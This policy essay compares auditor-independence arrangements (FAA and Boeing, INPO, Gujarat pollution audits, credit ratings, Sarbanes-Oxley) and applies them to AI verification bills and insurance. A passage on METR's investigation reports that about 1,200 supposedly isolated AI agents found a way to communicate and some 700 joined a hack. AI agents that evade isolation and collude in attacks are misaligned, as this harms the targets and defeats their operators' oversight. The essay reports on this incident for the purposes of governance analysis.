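The Department of Transportation's inspector general was more restrained in 2021, finding that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process but that the process had let the FAA badly misunderstand MCAS. It also found that Boeing's internal unit was not independent enough. The House staff acknowledged that some failures to tell the FAA had not broken the agency's rules. That makes the case more worrying as a precedent, because better compliance with the same rules might not have prevented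 the crashes.

The inspector general, quoted by Gates, saw a basic weakness in the FAA's reliance on the manufacturer to say which changes to an older plane were significant. Boeing did not identify MCAS as significant, so the FAA did not concentrate on it. Even a team of 25 engineers could probably have examined one piece of software closely if they had known it mattered.

Boeing still had influence after the FAA took certification work back from it. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

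### The reforms and the door plug

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but made manufacturers disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, and gave the agency a say in who could act as a representative. It also limited the FAA's ability to delegate decisions on new critical systems before checking the assumptions behind them, and barred managers from interfering with representatives. An expert panel created by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation against representatives.

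A month earlier, a panel called a door plug had blown off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in midair. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel to repair nearby rivets and put it back without the four bolts that should have held it in place. This was a production failure rather than a design flaw, and it suggests that delegation is not to blame for every safety failure. Since 2019 the FAA itself had issued the final airworthiness certificate for every new MAX, including this one, but a public official's final inspection could not easily reveal bolts missing behind a cabin wall.

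The FAA responded by limiting Boeing to 38 new MAX planes a month. It raised the limit to 42 in 2025 (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*), and the limit had reached 47 by the summer of 2026 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). A production limit is a useful penalty because it costs the company money without grounding every plane.

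In September 2025, Boeing and the FAA began issuing the final certificates for MAX and 787 planes in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) found similar production quality in both sets of weeks and returned the whole job to Boeing on July 20, 2026. This is decent evidence that Boeing's inspectors were no more lenient than the FAA's. But the comparison could not reveal faults that both groups missed, and the FAA's own inspectors presumably missed the fault in the Alaska Airlines plane.

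As of 2026, the FAA lets Boeing do the routine final checks but gives more of its own attention to new designs. When it approved the smaller MAX 7 in August, the FAA (2026) said it had done or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other novel or safety-critical systems.

| | INPO | Boeing's certification unit |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The industry, above the NRC's legal minimum | Congress and the FAA |
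| Who writes the standard? | INPO | The FAA |
| Who checks? | INPO's teams, with the NRC inspecting separately | Boeing employees, and the FAA for work it keeps |
| Who pays? | The utilities | Boeing |
| Who can punish a company? | Insurers and other executives, informally; the NRC, by fines and shutdowns | The FAA |
| Who can dismiss the experts? | Only the industry | The FAA, by withdrawing the authorization |

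INPO has a better record than Boeing's unit, although the unit looks more formally accountable because a public agency can dismiss it. INPO's inspectors depend on the industry but not on the plant they are inspecting, whereas a Boeing representative who delays a Boeing plane must keep working for Boeing. This difference probably matters, but two industries are too few to prove it.

### An overseer that knows what to ask

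The FAA's failure with MCAS could easily recur in AI. Suppose a developer hires a private expert body to test a model in the pathogen trial, and the experts find that it gives novices little help. The developer then connects the model to software that controls laboratory robots, but tells the experts that this is a minor update, so they don't repeat the trial. An official who understood the trial would ask for a new one, because the robots could do the delicate work that novices get wrong.

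An overseer therefore needs enough expertise to decide for itself which systems are new and dangerous. It can delegate familiar tests, but it should study anything new before deciding whether to delegate it. It also needs a source of information besides the company and its chosen experts. The NRC has such a source because its own inspectors work at the plants. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, sees only what developers choose to show it.

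Expertise alone is not enough. Some FAA specialists objected to Boeing's designs, but their managers overruled them. Requiring written reasons for overruling experts would help in such cases, as well as against political pressure.

### Are AI developers hostages of each other?

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on both industries to argue that voluntary safety programs can serve an important function in AI. The six companies that signed the White House accord could inspect each other's test environments and security. Their engineers would know where to look, much as INPO's do.

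AI developers have less reason than the utilities to do this well. When the utilities founded INPO, most sold electricity in separate territories, so they did not lose customers by helping one another. AI developers compete directly and might gain customers from a rival's accident. Competitors can still cooperate, as airlines do when they share safety data, but airlines do so under an agency that can ground them all.

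A law could create some of the missing exposure by making developers jointly liable for a catastrophe, as Reddy's account of Price-Anderson suggests. If six developers had to split $6 billion in damage equally, each would owe $1 billion, so the five careful ones would have a strong reason to inspect the sixth. But the careless developer would pay only a sixth of the bill. It may also keep its model and most of its customers, whereas a utility whose reactor melts down loses the reactor. Joint liability would therefore work better if the company at fault paid a larger share.

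Private insurance is a weaker source of pressure for now. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how insurers can encourage safer practices by charging safer companies less, but insurers are now retreating from AI. Those that refuse to cover it can't offer a developer lower premiums for a good inspection.

No American agency has a general power, like the NRC's or the FAA's, to halt a frontier model because it is unsafe. The EU's AI Office has one, and the FRONTIER Act would create a narrower one for emergencies. If no regulator has such a power, a company could ignore a private inspector's accurate criticism, as happened to INPO at Peach Bottom before the shutdown.

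Some writers doubt that nuclear power is a useful comparison. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and differs too much from nuclear technology. It criticizes the idea of an international agency modeled on the one that monitors nuclear material, not INPO. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear field, and domestic safety regulation is only one of the four areas they cover.

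The objection still partly applies to copying INPO. Reactors all do the same job, so INPO can rank them on the same scale, whereas two AI models may have quite different dangerous abilities. The objection applies much less to inspecting how developers work. All developers have to keep models inside test environments, protect the weights from theft and respond to staff who report a danger, and engineers from another company could judge how well they do these things.

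## Who pays the auditor: pollution, credit ratings and company accounts

The contrast between INPO and Boeing suggests that it matters who pays an inspector. Better evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where four economists changed how factories got their pollution auditors and then measured the pollution.

### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution in the plant's air and wastewater, and sends a report to the state's pollution regulator. The written rules were strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

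Regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were probably inventing readings.

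The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The economists worked with the regulator to put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

1. Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to pay for the measurements and leave a small profit.
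3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Late in the trial, the engineers made surprise visits to some of these plants too. The auditors had reported that 7% of the plants were over the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found that 59% were. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the law.

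Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to make such a false report. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution under the new rules, when their income no longer depended on pleasing the plant. The improvement therefore did not come from attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. Nearly all of this reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, probably because the regulator mostly reserved severe penalties for extreme violations. When its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times a limit, it threatened closure or cut off the utilities over 70% of the time, but it did so less than 10% of the time when a plant was only slightly over. Honest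 audits changed a plant's behavior only if a bad report was likely to bring a severe penalty. This is discouraging for AI audits with no penalty behind them, like those under the White House accord.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, because they had too few plants to test each one separately. Nobody can tell from the trial how much of the effect came from random assignment, the central pool, the repeat measurements or the bonuses. There is a hint about the bonuses, since reported pollution jumped when they began, but all the auditors in the new system became eligible at once, so there was no random comparison. (The bonuses resemble the vigilant payment in Bova and colleagues' model, because both depend on a check of the auditor's own work.)

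The parts probably depend on each other. If plants could choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business, even with some repeat measurements. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still invent readings. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of the work. A legislature that copied only one part, such as a rule about fees, could not expect the same result.

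The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. Pollution is unusually easy to check, because a second engineer can take a measurement at the same pipe. In the pathogen example, a second laboratory could repeat the trial with novices, but nobody can check an estimate of the chance that a model will help cause a pandemic by measuring it again.

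### Ratings that the seller paid for

Before 2008, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and paid an agency such as Moody's or Standard & Poor's to rate how safe they were. A bank that disliked the rating one agency was likely to give could go to another. Regulators gave the ratings legal force by letting banks hold less capital against highly rated securities and by barring some funds from buying anything else. Investors therefore had a reason to want a top rating even if they doubted it.

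The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to explain the crash, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Only six American companies had that rating in early 2010. Of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006, 83% were later downgraded. Rating complex securities brought in 44% of Moody's revenue that year.

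A Senate subcommittee published emails showing how rating agencies competed. In 2004, a Standard & Poor's employee complained of losing a huge deal to Moody's, which had asked for a much smaller cushion against losses. California's committee staff feared that SB 813 could lead to the same kind of shopping for leniency.

The agencies' other excuse is partly true. Their models badly underestimated the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices, as did many people who earned nothing from ratings. But Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest money also mattered. One compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers paid and an agency that investors paid. The gap was wider when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. The other study found that an agency's internal surveillance team judged mortgage-type securities more accurately than the team that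 dealt with clients.

Reformers first tried to change when the rating agencies were paid. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the agencies to charge for their work in advance, so that an issuer could not look at several ratings and pay only for the one it liked. In 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 to create a board that would assign an agency to each new complex security, an arrangement closer to the Gujarat trial. The final law replaced the board with a study, and the SEC never adopted the idea, so issuers still choose and pay the agencies.

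### What changed after Enron

Enron, an energy company in Houston, hid debts and losses in partnerships that it kept out of its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts year after year. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, including consulting. In February 2001 Andersen's partners met to discuss whether to keep such a risky client, and decided to keep it. One of them recorded afterward that the fees could reach $100 million a year. The following month Andersen took Carl Bass, an internal accounting specialist, off Enron matters after Enron complained about his objections.

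Enron admitted in November 2001 that it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million over several years, and went bankrupt weeks later. A jury convicted its auditor, Andersen, of obstructing justice for destroying documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and collapsed. The risk to its famous name had not been enough to make Andersen give up one lucrative client.

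Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which divides the work among several bodies:

- The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private organization, writes the accounting rules. The SEC can overrule it.
- Private audit firms check whether companies follow those rules.
- The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit that the act created, registers the audit firms, writes standards for audits, inspects the firms' work and fines them.
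- The SEC appoints the PCAOB's members, approves its budget and rules, and punishes companies that publish false accounts.

This is a working example of the third-way model on a national scale, and its best design feature is how the upper levels are funded. FASB and the PCAOB get most of their money from compulsory fees on public companies, so no company can threaten to stop paying. The act also stopped auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. But each company still chooses and pays its own auditor. Independent directors now make that choice instead of managers, which is an improvement, although the directors also answer to the company's shareholders. Three former SEC chairmen wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress left that out of the act.

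Compulsory funding does not protect a standard-setter from political pressure. In the early 1990s the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) planned to make companies count executives' stock options as an expense, which would have lowered reported profits. Technology companies objected, the US Senate voted 88 to 9 against the idea, and FASB dropped the plan. It adopted the rule ten years later, after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

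Audits can fall short even under this system. PCAOB inspectors found that 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. In 2024 the figure was 39% overall and 20% for the four largest firms. The inspectors mostly pick risky audits, so these figures don't estimate the rate for all audits, and a company's accounts can be correct even when the audit is poor. The figures are still high for a mature profession with detailed standards, more than 20 years after Sarbanes-Oxley, and AI auditors lack both the standards and the experience.

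The inspectors would find fewer problems if auditors knew in advance which audits would be inspected. In 2019 KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, agreed to pay $50 million, in part because former PCAOB employees it had hired obtained the board's secret lists of audits to inspect. KPMG staff used the lists to revise their work. The repeat measurements in Gujarat also depended on auditors not knowing in advance what would be checked.

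The House voted in May 2025 to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, but the proposal failed in the Senate because it broke the rules for budget bills. The PCAOB's chair resigned that July at the request of the SEC's new chair. In January 2026 the SEC appointed a new PCAOB chair and three other new board members, and it approved a PCAOB budget of about $362 million, 9% less than the year before. The government's power over the PCAOB makes the board accountable to the public, but it also allows an administration to weaken the board.

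| | Gujarat before the trial | Credit ratings before 2008 | Company accounts since 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | National and state authorities | Nobody; regulators relied on the agencies' judgment | Congress and the SEC |
| Who writes the standard? | The same authorities | Each agency | FASB for accounts, the PCAOB for audits |
| Who checks? | An auditor the plant chose | An agency the issuer chose | An audit firm the company chose, which the PCAOB inspects |
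| Who pays? | The plant | The issuer | The company, plus a levy for FASB and the PCAOB |
| Who can punish a company? | The state regulator | Investors, by refusing to buy | The SEC |
| Who can dismiss the checker? | The regulator, by withdrawing certification | The SEC, by withdrawing recognition | The PCAOB, by revoking registration |

### The same problem in the AI bills

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which the think tank LawAI republished, applies this experience to IVOs. It objects that developers would typically select and pay the organizations that certify them, so an IVO's financial interest could conflict with high standards. This would be true under the FRONTIER Act and in Connecticut, which created a pilot program for up to five IVOs in spring 2026. Certification there would help a company in court without fully protecting it.

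Lawmakers have dealt with part of the problem:

| | Gujarat's new rules | California's SB 813 | FRONTIER Act: annual audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker? | Chance | The company, if it wants one | The developer | The developer, from a licensed group |
| Who pays? | A central pool | The company may | The developer | Probably the developer |
| What limits the fee? | A flat rate that covers the work | Market rates, regardless of the result | The result can't affect it | Regulations not yet written |
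| Does anyone repeat the work? | Yes, for a random 20% | Not required | Not required | Only if the Under Secretary orders it |
| Does accuracy pay? | Yes, in the second year | No | No | Not directly, but an IVO can lose its license for missing a failure |

SB 813 bans paying an IVO for good results, but an IVO can still lose its client over an unfavorable report without anyone breaking that rule. If it earns $5 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five years, an unfavorable report in the first year puts $20 million of future income at risk.

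Licensing auditors helps by keeping the worst candidates out. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* makes this point in criticizing OpenAI's proposal for a federal law. It argues that the proposal is weaker than Anthropic's and the House draft because developers would hire their own auditor, who would not need a government license or safeguards for financial independence. But even with licensing, a developer can look for the most lenient approved auditor. Gujarat's auditors had government certificates too, and 29% of their readings were false passes.

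Congress could fix much of this without a new agency. The FRONTIER Act already makes large developers pay fees to cover the cost of registering them. Congress could charge very large developers a second fee, pool the money, and have the Under Secretary assign an IVO to each of these developers. The assignment should probably last several years, because an IVO needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial audits for the same reason.

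The small number of developers would make repeat checks less effective than in Gujarat. If an IVO writes two reports a year and each has a 20% chance of a repeat check, the IVO has a 64% chance of facing no check that year. The Under Secretary would do better to have a second IVO repeat the most important tests in every report. The economists detected cheating by Gujarat's auditors from a suspicious cluster of results just under the limit, but there would be too few IVO reports to reveal such a cluster.

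### METR and the free credits

Some AI evaluators avoid the payment problem by refusing companies' money. METR, which now has staff inside Anthropic, is funded by donations and has never accepted funding from an AI company, though it does use "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. It also turns down donations from employees of frontier developers. The founder of a new institute for AI auditing told Fortune (*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026) that it had accepted gifts from such employees, who "would love to see more accountability".

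Two METR employees and a researcher on contract from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 joined the attack. The investigators had about 1,300 records of the agents' work, many of them millions of words long or close to it. They could not read all of that themselves, so they had AI agents do much of the reading, using about $400,000 of credits that OpenAI provided free.

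Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reported on the credits the week after SB 813 passed, under a headline that linked them to the bill. The arrangement looks odd because a company under investigation supplied the investigation's main tool, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out that the model had misled them, though they noticed no case of it lying.

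METR's reliance on OpenAI for access was probably a more serious threat to its independence than the credits. The credits paid for computing, not salaries, and METR could not keep unused credits as income. But OpenAI chose whom to invite and set the dates the inquiry would cover. Its safeguards, the extent of the security breach and its plans to fix the problem were out of scope. OpenAI could also redact anything that was not public, although the investigators say that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. It did invite the team back twice and provide more data, which helped the investigators correct their early drafts.

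In a footnote, the investigators explain that METR's work depends on strong relationships with the companies, and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future. They say these concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, which few auditors in Gujarat or at Moody's would have done. METR's head, Barnes, had also listed free model access among the reasons METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*.

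So a nonprofit that takes no fees can still have a reason to soften its criticism. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and suggested that the law should force companies to accept outside investigators after serious incidents. That would address METR's worry, because a company could not respond to a harsh report by inviting nobody next time. The law could also require developers to supply computing power to whichever investigator an agency picked.

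Other evaluators are in a weaker position than METR. Many are small and could easily come to depend on the companies they evaluate, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. If donors lost interest, these evaluators might have no one else to fund them.

### Making insurers do the checking

The essay in AI Frontiers proposes using insurers instead of auditors chosen by the developer. The law would require developers to buy liability insurance, and an insurer that misjudged a developer's risk would lose its own money.

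Suppose a developer must carry $1 billion of cover, and a careful insurer estimates a 1% chance per year of having to pay it all. Ignoring the insurer's costs, the annual premium is $10 million. If the developer improves its security and the chance falls to 0.4%, the premium falls to $4 million, saving the developer $6 million a year. A careless insurer that charged $4 million without that improvement would expect to lose $6 million a year. An IVO that made the same mistake would still collect its fee and would lose nothing unless somebody noticed.

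LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments to California's advisers, argues that liability grows automatically with the risk. It also argues that liability leaves the choice of safeguards to the companies, which often know the cheapest ones, rather than to the government.

Insurers have too little incentive to reward safeguards against catastrophes. If a pandemic would do $1 trillion of damage, a safeguard that cuts its yearly chance from 0.1% to 0.05% prevents $500 million of expected harm a year. But if the insurer's policy pays out at most $1 billion, the safeguard saves the insurer only $500,000 a year, so it would not offer a larger discount than that. An insurer that ignored the pandemic risk could undercut its rivals by up to $1 million a year, and would have a 99% chance of going a decade without discovering its mistake. Hadfield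 and Clark's private regulators had the same problem with disasters too rare to count.

Insurers are struggling to price even ordinary AI risks. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents. One worry is that thousands of businesses rely on the same few models, so a single fault could produce thousands of claims at once. AI Central's *The coverage gap* adds that in January the company that writes standard policy wording for most American commercial insurers published forms that let them exclude generative AI. If no insurer would sell the coverage, a law requiring it would amount to a ban.

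The insurers also lack information. They can't see which models their customers run or whether the safety controls exist, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. The market for insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. LawAI says that market started slowly partly because companies did not have to report most attacks and hid them to protect their reputations. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* concludes that, without independent evaluations of models, insurers are pricing uncertainty instead of risk. In Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, even supporters of insurance concede that good models of frontier AI risk do not yet exist.

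One reply from defenders is that insurers can create knowledge as well as use it. In a post for LawAI, an employee of an AI insurance company compares AI insurers to a fire insurer that covers a whole neighborhood. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbors but isn't rewarded for it. The insurer, however, gains from every house that doesn't burn. An insurer that covered several AI developers would similarly gain from safety research that helped them all.

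*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer owned by the frontier AI companies. It would enforce standards, review incidents and pay for shared research, much as the nuclear utilities' insurer uses inspections by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Large American law firms already insure one another this way, although they compete for clients (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). A mutual insurer would know far more about AI than an ordinary one. But its owners would also be its customers, and they could agree to be lenient with one another, particularly about harms too large for the insurer to cover.

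Another reply is to raise more money from investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes selling them catastrophe bonds. Their money would sit in a separate fund, and the developer would pay them something like a premium. If a defined disaster happened, they would lose what they put in. This guarantees that the money exists, but investors would probably know less about a model's dangers than an insurer.

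Trout (2024) proposes a public program backed by the government, which can pay for losses that would bankrupt any insurer. Developers that use more than a certain amount of computing power would have to join and pay according to the risk they created. The state would deal with developers directly rather than through insurers, so it could set the price to encourage safety. This answers the objection about the insurer's limited funds better than the private schemes do. But it gives up the advantage of private money at stake, because officials would not lose their own savings if they set the price too low, and developers would lobby them for a low price. Trout also accepts that no government could pay for the end of humanity, so the financial argument does not extend to existential risk.

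Insurance and IVOs may work better together than separately. CSIS proposes combining licensed IVOs with a federal backstop for catastrophic losses. If IVOs were hired by insurers instead of developers, they would work for clients who usually want the truth, at least about losses they would have to pay. A public agency could assign a second IVO to examine the catastrophic risks and pay it from a levy on developers.
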